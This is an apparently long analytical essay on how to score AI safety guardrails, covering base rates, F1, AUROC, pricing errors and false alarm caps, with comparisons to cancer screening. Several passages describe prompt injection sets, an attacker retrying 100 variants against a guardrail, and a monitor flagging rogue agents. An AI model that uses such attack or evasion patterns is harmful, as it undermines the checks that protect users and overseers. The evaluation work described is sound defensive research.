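PolyGuard's F1 is clearly higher than the stricter classifier's when half the items are harmful, and the two scores are about equal when one item in ten is harmful. When one item in 10,000 is harmful, the stricter classifier's F1 is more than 40 times PolyGuard's. Only the share of harmful items differs between these comparisons. In the service with a million requests a day, PolyGuard's rates would mean catching 90 of the 100 harmful requests with about 91,000 false alarms, while the stricter classifier would catch 50 with 1,000 false alarms.

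The base rate also distorts averages over several datasets. PolyGuard's error rates would give an F1 of 0.58 on ToxicChat, where 7% of prompts are harmful, and 0.90 on XSTest, where 44% are. An average of the two scores depends on the share of harmful prompts in each dataset as well as on the guardrail's performance.

When harmful items are common, flagging everything also gets a high F1. A rule that flagged all of TRACE's prompts would have perfect recall and 57% precision, for an F1 of about 0.73. Six of the 18 guardrails scored lower. They may be poor classifiers, but no operator would replace them with a rule that blocks every user.

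In a test by Harsh and colleagues, the F1 ranking of all five guardrails reversed when the definition of an unsafe prompt changed. Most of their prompts carry an automatic toxicity score, and they repeated the test with different cut-offs for calling a prompt unsafe. With the loosest definition, 91% of items were unsafe and Qwen Guard had the best F1, at 0.82. With the strictest, 25% were unsafe and Qwen Guard had the worst, at 0.49. The guardrails' verdicts were the same throughout. The base rate is not the only cause of the reversal, since relabelling also changes which prompts count as harmful, but a buyer who saw only one of the F1 tables would not know that the ranking could reverse.

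Accuracy on a balanced test is easier to interpret, because it is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that pass. The BELLS score works in nearly the same way. In both, a rise of one percentage point in false alarms cancels a gain of one point in recall. In the million-request service, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 harmless requests, while one point of recall is a single harmful one. That weighting might be right if the harmful request were for help with a weapon of mass destruction. But BELLS weights its two halves equally for the sake of balance, and does not estimate how much harm either error does.

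### Caution and skill

Comparing guardrails at their shipped thresholds mixes how well a model tells harmful items from harmless ones with how readily it raises an alarm. Hu measured that readiness directly with Safety-Flag, which uses about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful. Each general-purpose model gets the same instruction to flag an item or leave it. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

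Two stronger models make the difficulty clearer.

| Model | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Qwen has the higher accuracy. But if the harmful and harmless scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, these two operating points would lie on almost the same ROC curve. The models would then be equally good at separating harmful from harmless inputs, and the only difference would be that Qwen raises alarms more readily. Whether this is true depends on the real score distributions, which can't be determined from one operating point per model.

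A shipped threshold also may not reflect anyone's considered judgement. Hu's instruction labelled the two options A and B. When Hu swapped the letters, the more common type of error changed in 4 of 12 tests, all with Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. A benchmark that uses these models' verdicts without correcting for this partly measures their bias toward a letter.

Dedicated guardrails have settings of this kind too. Qwen Guard can label a prompt "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, which gave the model a recall of 84% and first place among the 14 guardrails. Their precision figure implies that it also flagged about 46% of the prompts that the automatic toxicity score labelled harmless. If "controversial" counts as safe, recall drops to 47% and the false alarm rate to about 7%, and the model falls to tenth place. *TWGuard* reports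 that the stricter setting of a related model raised its F1 but tripled its false alarms.

The effects of the base rate and of caution can combine. Hu calculated the cost of each model's errors under different conditions. OLMo came fourth of five in the main F1 ranking, but its errors had the lowest cost when 1% of items were harmful, even if a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm. It flags less than the others, which matters most when nearly everything is harmless. But with a false alarm counted as 1 and a miss as 10, OLMo's errors cost 0.15 per item, while a rule that never raised an alarm would have cost 0.10. Under those conditions, none of the six models was worth running at its default setting.

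Testers can reduce the confusion by reporting how they set each threshold. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of the documentation for a Mozilla.ai software library, allows two scores into the same ranking only if they share a dataset version, labelling scheme, measure, threshold policy and test software. An F1 score measured at a threshold of 0.5 therefore can't be ranked against one measured at whatever threshold maximised it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the classifiers' false alarm rates can still differ.

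The argument from shipped verdicts therefore justifies testing guardrails at their default settings, but it doesn't justify reporting only F1. A user who has both error rates can work out precision for their own traffic. TRACE, Artificial Analysis and Safety-Flag all report the two rates, or equivalent figures, alongside their headline scores.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

AUROC avoids both problems because it depends on neither the base rate nor the shipped threshold. But the statistician David Hand argued in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) that it has a more fundamental fault, because using it means judging different classifiers by different standards.

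His argument starts by assigning a loss of $c$ to a false alarm and $1-c$ to a miss, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. The expected loss is lowest when the operator flags every item whose chance of being harmful is greater than $c$. If the two errors are equally bad, $c$ is 0.5, and the operator should flag anything more likely harmful than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, $c$ is 0.1, and the operator should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful.

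Write $L(c)$ for the average cost per item when the operator uses the best threshold for $c$, and $\pi$ for the share of test items that are harmful. Provided that a higher score always means a higher chance of harm, Hand's result is

$$1-\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2\pi(1-\pi)}\int_0^1 L(c)\,w(c)\,dc$$

AUROC is thus an average of the classifier's cost over many possible values of $c$, with weights $w(c)$. These weights are the distribution, across the test items, of the chance of harm that each item's score implies, so they differ between classifiers. Suppose that many of one classifier's scores imply a 50% chance of harm, while many of another's imply 10%. The AUROC of the first then largely reflects an assumption that misses and false alarms are equally bad, and the AUROC of the second largely reflects an assumption that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Hand called this nonsensical,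 because how bad a miss is depends on the problem and not on which classifier someone uses.

Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in *A coherent interpretation of AUC as a measure of aggregated classification performance* (2011). Hand had assumed that the operator always uses the best threshold for the costs. They considered an operator who instead picks a test item at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs turn out to be. If every value of $c$ is equally likely, the expected cost per item, in the notation above, is

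$$\frac{\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2}{4} + \pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

AUROC is the only term in this formula that depends on the classifier. So a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss, and the same standard applies to every classifier.

Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos returned to the question in *When is the area under the ROC curve an appropriate measure of classifier performance?* (2013). They argued that the incoherence arises whenever the decision about an item depends on that item alone, and does not come from interpreting errors as costs. They accepted that AUROC can be coherent if the decision also depends on other items, as when an operator flags the top-scoring share of a batch, but thought that this requires an assumption that is seldom appropriate.

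Hand's objection applies to using AUROC to choose the more useful classifier, not to reading it as the chance that a harmful item scores higher than a harmless one. The 2011 reply helps less with that choice than it seems to, because using a random item's score as the threshold makes every flag rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. An operator who can flag only 1% of traffic gains little from an average that gives a flag rate of 80% the same weight as 1%.

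Hand's alternative, the H measure, still averages over misclassification costs but uses the same weights for every classifier. Someone has to choose those weights, and his 2009 default puts most of the weight near the point where a false alarm and a miss are equally bad.

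## The case for pricing both errors, or for capping missed harm

Hand's H measure averages over many possible costs of a miss and a false alarm. An operator who knows those costs can skip the averaging and choose the classifier and threshold with the lowest expected cost. Supporters of this approach agree with the Neyman-Pearson camp that accuracy is the wrong measure, but they want operators to assign a cost to each error instead of limiting one. Others, concerned about catastrophic harm, would keep the limit but apply it to misses instead of false alarms.

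### Expected cost

Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. With base rate $\pi$, false alarm rate $f$ and recall $r$, the average cost per item is

$$C_F(1-\pi)f + C_M\,\pi(1-r)$$

Lowering the threshold a little raises both $f$ and $r$. This is worth doing as long as the extra harm caught is worth more than the extra false alarms. At the best threshold the two are equal, so the derivative of the cost with respect to $f$ is zero:

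$$\frac{dr}{df} = \frac{C_F}{C_M}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. The curve is steep at the bottom left and flattens towards the top right, so the operator should lower the threshold until the slope falls to the value on the right side. Provost and Fawcett derive the same slope in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* and give an example with five negative items for every positive one. If both errors are equally bad, the best slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best slope is 1/5, and the classifier should flag far more items.

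Accuracy is the special case in which both errors count equally. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that this assumption is rarely sensible. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of the conferences.

An operator can often choose a classifier without knowing exactly how many false alarms a miss is worth. In the earlier invented example, classifier A had the higher AUROC, but B had the higher recall at false alarm rates below 8.1%. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and each classifier runs at its own best threshold, B has the lower expected cost until a miss is worth about 6,200 false alarms, above which A does. An operator who puts the figure between 100 and 5,000 can therefore pick B without narrowing the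 range. Accuracy on a balanced test favoured A because, at this base rate, using it amounts to counting a miss as 9,999 false alarms.

Provost and Fawcett turn this into a general method. They plot every candidate's ROC curve on one graph and draw the convex hull, the tightest outer boundary that never bends inwards. A classifier whose curve never touches the hull can't have the lowest expected loss, whatever the base rate and however the two errors are weighted, so the developer can discard it.

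### The price inside a budget

The slope formula also works backwards. A false alarm budget fixes a point on the ROC curve, and the slope at that point, together with the base rate, gives the price of a miss at which the budget would be the best choice. For classifier A, whose harmless and harmful scores have means of 0 and 2, the slope at threshold $t$ is the ratio of the two densities, $e^{2t-2}$. A 1% budget puts the threshold at 2.326, where the slope is 14.2, so

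$$\frac{C_M}{C_F} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{14.2} = \frac{9{,}999}{14.2} \approx 700$$

In the service with a million requests a day, raising A's budget from 1% to 1.07% would add about 700 false alarms and catch one more harmful request. An operator who could handle the extra false alarms but stays at 1% is acting as if catching that request were not worth 700 false alarms.

| False alarm budget | Implied price of a miss with A | Implied price of a miss with B |
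|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,700 false alarms | about 11,000 |
| 1% | about 700 | about 1,350 |
| 0.1% | about 150 | about 170 |

A stricter budget implies that the operator will accept fewer false alarms to prevent one miss. Whether 700 is reasonable depends on the harm. An operator might refuse 700 more harmless requests to stop one serious attempt to build a biological weapon, but not to stop one insult.

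The base rate matters just as much. By OpenAI's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, disallowed sexual content was about eight times as common as harassment. If a classifier's scores looked like A's for both, a 1% false alarm budget for each would make a missed case of harassment equivalent to about 820 false alarms and a missed case of sexual content equivalent to about 100. Nobody would have chosen that difference, which arises only because harassment was rarer.

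The table also shows that a 1% budget implies a price almost twice as high with B as with A. This resembles Hand's complaint that AUROC applies different costs to different classifiers. It doesn't affect comparisons at a fixed false alarm rate, where the classifier with the higher recall has the lower total cost at any price, but the implied price matters when someone chooses the budget.

### Net benefit and decision curves

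Doctors make the same trade when they decide whom to send for a biopsy. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, a way to compare tests for doctors who weigh the errors differently. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains it with prostate cancer. The method starts from the threshold probability, which is the lowest risk of cancer at which a doctor would order a biopsy. A doctor with a 10% threshold would do ten biopsies to find one cancer, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

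A threshold probability $p$ therefore gives an exchange rate $w = p/(1-p)$ between the two errors, and the net benefit of a test is

$$\text{net benefit} = r\pi - f(1-\pi)\,w$$

The first term counts the cancers found. The second converts the unnecessary biopsies into the same unit and subtracts them. In the paper's hypothetical study, 10% of the men have high-grade cancer, and a test finds 40% of these cancers with a false alarm rate of 10%. At a threshold probability of 10%, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01, or 0.03, which is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. At that threshold, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of zero, the same as biopsying no one. But for a doctor with a threshold of 5%, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0.053, compared with 0.035 for the test. A decision curve plots these values over the range of thresholds that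 reasonable doctors might hold. Vickers and colleagues end that range at 20% for this disease.

The same calculation works for guardrails. The table applies it to the service with 100 harmful requests in a million, using the error rates that PolyGuard-8B had in *TRACE* (90.4% recall and 9.1% false alarms) and those of the stricter invented classifier (50% and 0.1%). Net benefit is the number of harmful requests caught per day, after deducting the false alarms.

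| A miss is worth | PolyGuard-8B's error rates | Stricter classifier | No guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | −820 | 40 | 0 |
| 700 false alarms | −40 | 49 | 0 |
| 2,000 false alarms | 45 | 50 | 0 |
| 5,000 false alarms | 72 | 50 | 0 |

With PolyGuard's rates, a guardrail does more harm than good unless a miss is at least as bad as about 1,000 false alarms, and it beats the stricter classifier only if a miss is worse than about 2,200. PolyGuard's higher F1 on a balanced test does not show either threshold.

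Flores and colleagues show that net benefit is expected cost on a different scale, so the two rank classifiers identically at any given costs. For a publisher who wants a single number but doesn't know each reader's costs, they propose averaging expected cost over only a plausible range of threshold probabilities, such as 5% to 20%. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of a classifier's predicted probabilities, averages over the whole range from 0% to 100%, including thresholds that no doctor would accept.

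### Can anyone state the costs?

Defenders of the Neyman-Pearson approach usually reply that nobody knows these prices. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of disease screening, where some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to express as a cost. Guardrails have the same difficulty with both false alarms and missed harm. *TWGuard* reports that false positives in deployment annoyed users and raised maintenance costs. A company could estimate the maintenance costs, but it would struggle to put a price on the annoyance, and even more on the harm from helping someone make a weapon.

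Even if the costs were known, pricing both errors would have drawbacks. Tong and colleagues object that training a classifier with cost weights gives no probabilistic control over its error rates. Suppose an operator considers a miss as bad as 700 false alarms and sets A's threshold to minimise expected cost, but believes that one request in 1,000 is harmful when the true figure is one in 10,000. The false alarm rate will then be 12% instead of 1%, or about 119,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. A Neyman-Pearson threshold would not change because of this mistake.

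Calculating a threshold from prices also requires scores that are true probabilities. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) priced both wrong answers and deferrals, then applied a fixed break-even rule to the classifiers' confidence scores. In seven set-ups with prompted language models, the rule deferred every ticket because the scores were weak or carried no information. Choosing the threshold on calibration data worked better and lowered the modelled cost for all four trained classifiers.

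Expected cost also gives every false alarm the same weight, which is wrong once a review team can't take on more work. Flores and colleagues treat a fixed quota of alarms as a separate problem. They show that when the number of flagged items is fixed, net benefit and recall rank classifiers in the same order. The two camps should therefore choose the same classifier if the budget comes from a real limit on staff.

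Supporters of pricing can answer that a budget still implies a price for each error but leaves it unstated. Tian and Feng (2021) inadvertently give this argument some support in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*. Their method doesn't require the user to state any costs, but it solves the Neyman-Pearson problem by turning it into a cost-sensitive one, so costs still enter the calculation. Vickers and colleagues argue more bluntly that nobody can use a predicted risk of 40% to make a decision without being able to say whether that risk is high or low.

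This answer seems right about how to choose a budget. An operator who picked 1% because it is a round number should work out the implied price and see whether they would defend it. *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers* works in the other direction, calculating target sensitivity and specificity from a disease's prevalence and the ratio of benefit to cost. But pricing is a poor way to control a deployed classifier. An operator can check a false alarm rate against live traffic, while a mistaken price or base rate may go unnoticed until the alarms arrive.

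### Capping missed harm

Some harms are so grave that an operator may refuse to trade them against false alarms. The natural rule is then to cap the miss rate and accept the lowest false alarm rate that the cap allows. Mathematically, this is the same problem as capping false alarms, with the classes swapped. The best rule still ranks items by their likelihood ratio, but uses a very different threshold.

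With a 10% cap on misses, classifier A has to flag 24% of harmless items and B 49%, so A is now clearly the better choice. With a 1% cap, A has to flag 63% of them. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the 10% cap implies that one miss is as bad as about 18,000 false alarms, and the 1% cap implies about 140,000. Weighting misses that heavily might be right for a biological weapon. But no general chatbot could refuse a quarter of its harmless traffic, so the approach suits narrow uses or a first stage whose alarms only trigger another check.

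Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, built guardrails with a cap on the rate of missed attacks. Each guardrail is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to block or allow an input. Many hosted models return only a verdict, with no score to set a threshold on, so the method varies the wording of the instructions instead. It tests candidate wordings on held-out attacks and keeps those that it can show, with high confidence, have a miss rate below the cap. Among these, it picks the one that allows the largest share of harmless inputs.

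In the more successful of two versions, a language model also rewrites the instructions between tests, using examples of missed attacks and blocked harmless inputs. The table shows this version's results with GPT-5.4-mini on two sets of prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The attacks in BIPIA are hidden inside documents, while those in Deepset are stated directly.

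| Cap on misses | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: harmless inputs blocked | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

The guardrails stayed within every cap on new test items. On BIPIA, though, the false alarm rate was 11% even under a cap that allowed 30% of attacks to be missed.

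Jawad and colleagues also let an attacker try up to 100 variants of each attack. A guardrail with a 10% cap still let through no more than 7% of the attacks, while one using instructions from a standard optimiser let through 80%. But the capped guardrail in this test, which used the older GPT-4o-mini, also blocked 42% of harmless inputs. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts like these.

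### What recall alone can show

Harsh and colleagues are also concerned about missed harm, but they set no limit on either error. They ranked 14 open guardrails by recall, which they call "the critical metric". Their tables list precision, accuracy and other measures but no false alarm rates.

A reader can calculate each guardrail's false alarm rate from its recall and the area under its ROC curve. Each guardrail returned only a label, so its curve has a single operating point, and the area under it is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that pass. The false alarm rate is therefore one plus recall, minus twice the area.

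| Guardrail | Rank by recall | Recall | False alarm rate, derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 1 | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 2 | 77% | 31% |
| PoliteGuard | 9 | 59% | 54% |
| ShieldGemma | 11 | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 12 | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 13 | 25% | 7% |

Readers could also calculate false alarm rates from a figure in the paper, but the figure matches the tables only for Qwen Guard. For GPT-OSS Safeguard, the figure implies a rate of about 21%. All the harmless prompts come from a dataset made for studying toxic text, so rates on everyday traffic would probably be lower.

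PoliteGuard, a classifier for politeness, flags harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones, yet it ranks above ShieldGemma. A rule that flagged 60% of prompts at random would have ranked ninth. Qwen Guard and ShieldGemma are ten places apart, but if we make the same assumption about their scores as we did for Hu's two stronger models, they differ mainly in how readily they flag prompts.

In a starker example from *StepShield*, one monitor that matches fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue agents but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. In a test where 8.1% of agents were rogue, 8.9% of its alarms were correct, so a flagged agent was barely more likely to be rogue than an agent picked at random.

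Recall is still useful on its own. A guardrail with low recall misses most of the harm as shipped, which is a problem at any false alarm rate. Comparing recall across kinds of harm can also reveal a guardrail's blind spots, because the threshold is the same for all of them. Llama Guard, for example, caught 81% of violent prompts but only 21% of threats.

### Harm that nobody has listed

A miss rate can be measured only on harmful items already collected. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out that harmful behaviour has "no natural specification", and that testing by simulated attackers shows only that the attempted attacks failed. To look for gaps between known examples, they trained three toxic-text classifiers and recorded the activations that 10,000 harmful prompts produced just before the final score. They then drew boxes around these activations and calculated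 the lowest score anywhere inside each box.

Every arrangement of boxes contained points that the classifier would let pass, even when the threshold was low enough to catch every harmful item in the evaluation set. A measured miss rate of zero therefore did not rule out gaps. The result is limited because a box also encloses empty space between the examples and the method can't turn a point back into text, so nobody knows whether a real prompt would land in one of the gaps.

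The larger difficulty is that attackers adapt. Ordinary users have no reason to cause false alarms by making harmless requests look harmful, but attackers actively try to increase misses by finding harmful requests that look harmless. A cap on misses holds only for attacks like those in the calibration set, and Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate their guarantee.

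### Capping both errors

An operator who wants to limit both errors can use Rava and Gang's two-threshold method, which leaves uncertain items undecided and counts errors only among the rest. It is designed to leave as few items undecided as possible while keeping both error rates within their caps.

If the distributions are known, the best rule sets two thresholds on the likelihood ratio. In practice, the method starts from any trained score and a calibration set with examples of both classes. It tries every pair of thresholds and counts the decisions and errors in each class. A pair passes if it makes so few errors that a true error rate above either cap would be very unlikely. The final rule uses the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold among the pairs that pass.

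Rava and Gang prove that both error rates stay within their caps with at least 95% probability, even though trying so many pairs could let a bad one through by chance. As with an ordinary Neyman-Pearson rule, this guarantee still holds if only the share of harmful items changes.

Capping both errors can leave many items undecided. In simulations with two classes as far apart as A's, caps of 10% on both errors left 42.2% of items undecided. A rule based on the true distributions would have left 19.4%, so much of the indecision came from having only 500 calibration items per class. When the classes were 1.5 times as far apart, the undecided share fell to 1.7%. On COMPAS, the dataset about reoffending, the method left 35.5% of people undecided with caps of 30%, 64.0% with caps of 25%, and 95.8% with caps of 20%.

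Guardrails would need a much tighter cap on false alarms. If an operator used A's scores with caps of 1% on false alarms and 10% on misses, the best rule would leave 43% of harmless requests and 67% of harmful ones undecided, even with perfect knowledge of both distributions. In the million-request service, that is about 430,000 requests a day, including 67 of the 100 harmful ones. Both caps would hold, but how much harm got through would depend mainly on the second check.

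## How medical screening limits false alarms

Cancer screening relies on a second check too. Doctors test large numbers of people who feel well, nearly all of whom are healthy, and send those with suspicious results for scans or biopsies. Over decades, doctors have worked out how many false alarms such a system can tolerate, and their approach is close to the Neyman-Pearson method of capping the false alarm rate and then detecting as many true cases as possible.

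In medical screening, a test's specificity is one minus its false alarm rate, so a specificity of 99.5% means that 0.5% of healthy people get a false alarm. "Recall" means calling a patient back for more tests, not the share of cancers that a test finds, which is called sensitivity.

### Starting from the false alarm rate

Biomarkers are measurable signs of disease, such as the level of a protein in the blood. *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) sets out five phases of research for turning a biomarker into a screening test. It calls a low false alarm rate "a very high priority", because even a small rate puts many healthy people through costly procedures and stress.

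Baker, Kramer and Srivastava (2002), in *Markers for early detection of cancer*, suggested targets of a 1% false alarm rate and 80% sensitivity. They took both from mammography, which doctors generally accept because randomised trials have measured its effect on deaths. Suppose 3 in 1,000 people have the cancer, as in one of their examples. Among 100,000 people, a test that meets both targets finds 240 of the 300 cancers and raises 997 false alarms, so about 19% of the people it flags have cancer. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase that share only to 23%, while raising the false alarm rate to 5% would cut it to less than 5%. Baker and colleagues therefore look only at "the leftmost sliver of the ROC curve" when they judge a marker.

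Pepe and colleagues turned the priority into a procedure. Before looking at the data, researchers choose α, the highest false alarm rate they could accept, and $r_0$, the lowest acceptable sensitivity. Samples from people without cancer fix the threshold, and samples from people with cancer then show how many cases the marker finds at that threshold. The marker passes if the data reject the hypothesis

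$$\text{ROC}(\alpha) \le r_0$$

where $\text{ROC}(\alpha)$ is the marker's sensitivity at a false alarm rate of α. This is the Neyman-Pearson constraint with a pass mark added.

Fixing the false alarm rate also lets researchers see how early a marker can detect disease. PSA is a blood protein that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. Pepe and colleagues found that, at a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected about 80% of cancers at diagnosis, 60% two years earlier and 40% four years earlier. Baker and colleagues used approximate values from another group's data to compare two ovarian cancer markers at a false alarm rate of 2%. CA125 detected 78% of cancers and prostasin detected 32%, while a rule that combined them detected 92%.

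One threshold may not suit everyone. If age or smoking changes a marker's level in healthy people, Pepe and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each age or smoking group to keep the false alarm rate low in all of them.

The acceptable rate also depends on what happens after an alarm. A high PSA may lead to a needle biopsy, but an abnormal CA125 may lead to surgery that opens the abdomen. Baker and colleagues argue that a more invasive follow-up requires a lower false alarm rate. Ovarian cancer is also very rare in women without symptoms. *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer*, a review of blood tests for the disease, gives a prevalence of about 1 in 2,500 among postmenopausal women. At that base rate, a test that met the mammography targets would raise about 31 false alarms for every cancer it found.

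The same review describes AUROC as useful for deciding where to refer women who already have a suspicious mass. Cancer is much more common among them, and a false alarm does less harm because they need investigation anyway.

According to *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, a target borrowed from mammography may not suit another disease, and researchers rarely have a well-justified target of their own.

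### A blood test for many cancers

The Galleri blood test checks DNA fragments for patterns of chemical marks shared by many kinds of cancer, and predicts where in the body the cancer began. It is designed around a total false alarm rate of about 0.5% for all these cancers. By contrast, ten separate tests, each with a 1% false alarm rate, could together flag almost 10% of healthy people.

Two large trials reported full results in 2026. PATHFINDER 2 recruited 35,878 people in the United States who were at least 50 and had no suspected cancer (Giridhar, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026, *Safety and Performance Results from Pathfinder 2, a Registrational Study*). After 12 months, the researchers could assess the test's performance in 32,007 of them. The test had flagged 287 of these people, of whom 173 had cancer. The other trial, NHS-Galleri, recruited more than 142,000 people in England and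 offered half of them the test every year on top of their usual screening. NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?* gives the figures for the trial's test group.

| | PATHFINDER 2 | NHS-Galleri |
|---|---|---|
| People with a positive result | 0.9% | 0.91% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 99.55% |
| False alarm rate | 0.4% | 0.45% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 39.3% | 30.7% |
| Precision | 60.3% | 52.0% |

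The test stayed within its false alarm budget in both trials, and more than half of its alarms were correct, but it missed most cancers. Ranking tests by sensitivity alone would put it below almost any test with a looser threshold. Accuracy would be no better as a guide. Only about 1.5% of the people tested in NHS-Galleri had cancer, so a test that never gave a positive result would have been about as accurate.

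Sensitivity varies a lot between cancers. In PATHFINDER 2 it was 69.8% for 12 cancers that cause two-thirds of cancer deaths in the United States. Of the 151 new cancers the test found, 53% were at stage I or II, when treatment is more likely to work, and another 18% were at stage III. These shares don't show the test's sensitivity at each stage, because they leave out the cancers it missed.

### Two false alarm rates in mammography

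Breast screening services in England work under official limits on how many women they call back. The *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards*, last updated in 2024, set the acceptable level at less than 9% of women at a first screen and less than 4% at later screens. The more ambitious "achievable" levels are 7% and 3%. The stated purpose is to avoid referring women for unnecessary tests.

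These limits cap the rate of all flags, not just false alarms, because the women called back include those who have cancer. They are also based more on past results than on a calculation of costs. According to *Breast screening supporting information*, the programme lowered the limit for first screens from 10% to 9% based on services' results from 2016 to 2019.

A woman called back after a mammogram often needs only more imaging, and she has a biopsy if the finding still looks suspicious. Baker and colleagues based their 1% false alarm target on mammography, counting only biopsies. In three studies, between 0.5% and 1.3% of the women screened had a biopsy that found no cancer. Mammography therefore has two false alarm rates, a higher one for callbacks and a lower one for biopsies. An operator could likewise set a separate false alarm limit for each stage of a cascade of safety classifiers.

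The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI can help radiologists find more cancers without calling back many more women. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening, as they report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms in the highest of ten risk bands, and one read the rest.

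Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results a year later in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). They added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This allowed them to calculate sensitivity.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
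|---|---|---|
| Women called back | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Precision | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Because specificity was equal, the difference in sensitivity is easy to interpret. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers with seven more false alarms, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

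The radiologists kept the false alarm rate down by overruling the software; nobody set a threshold to make the rates match. They were told to call back women whose mammograms the software marked as extra-high risk, unless the finding was obviously false. Hernström and colleagues report that they called back only 38.9% of these women. Calling back all of them would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 called back in the AI group. MASAI therefore measured how well radiologists and software work together, so its specificity is not that of the software alone.

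A high AUROC does not guarantee a low callback rate, as another AI system shows. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested a commercial product on 55,916 past mammography screens from a Scottish screening service. The product's AUROC was 0.95, but at its preset threshold it would have called back 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had called back.

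New thresholds for that site lowered the product's flag rate to 13.0% on the screens kept for testing. At that rate it flagged 91.4% of the cancers that the service had found, compared with 86.1% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. But the radiologist wanted to call back only 5.4% of the women. The product may have found more cancers only because it flagged more than twice as many people, and a fair comparison would measure its sensitivity when it also flags 5.4%.

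### Follow-up tests and repeated rounds

A confirmatory test makes a first-stage false alarm much less harmful, because doctors don't start cancer treatment based on a blood test alone. This can make even very low precision acceptable. *Prospective Study Using Plasma Apolipoprotein A2-Isoforms to Screen for High-Risk Status* reports on screening for pancreatic cancer with a blood marker that had a specificity of 98.8%. Of the 54 people who had scans after a positive result, one had cancer. The researchers called the marker a reasonable first screen given how rare the disease is. The same precision would be hard to justify if each positive result led directly to abdominal surgery.

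In PATHFINDER 2, 213 people had an invasive procedure after a positive blood test, although nine in ten of these procedures were nonsurgical. Giridhar and colleagues report that such procedures were 1.8 times as likely for people who had cancer as for people who did not. Based on these figures, roughly half of the people with a false alarm appear to have had an invasive procedure. The median wait between the test result and a final answer was 48 days.

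People are also screened repeatedly, so false alarms accumulate. If the tests were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.45% would give about 9% of healthy people at least one false alarm over 20 yearly tests. At 1.5%, the rate in MASAI, about 14% of healthy women would have at least one after ten mammograms. If some harmless condition sets off the test every year in the same people, fewer people get a false alarm, but those people get several. Chatbot users are screened far more often than patients, since someone may send 20 messages in an afternoon.

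Repeated screening also makes it harder to say what counts as a false alarm. When a patient tests positive two years before doctors diagnose liver cancer, the test may have detected a small tumour or it may have been wrong, and nobody can tell which without knowing when the tumour began. *Evaluating screening approaches for hepatocellular carcinoma* therefore calculates sensitivity under several definitions, which count positive results as correct over increasingly long periods before diagnosis.

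### When a good test may not help

The last of Pepe and colleagues' phases tests whether screening reduces deaths. They gave several reasons why a test that finds cancer early might not save lives. Treatment may not work on the cancers it finds, people may not follow through, or the costs and harms of false alarms may be too high. Some of the cancers might never have caused trouble, which doctors call overdiagnosis. A trial needs about 650 deaths from a cancer to detect a 20% reduction in deaths from it, so these trials are very large and researchers have run few of them.

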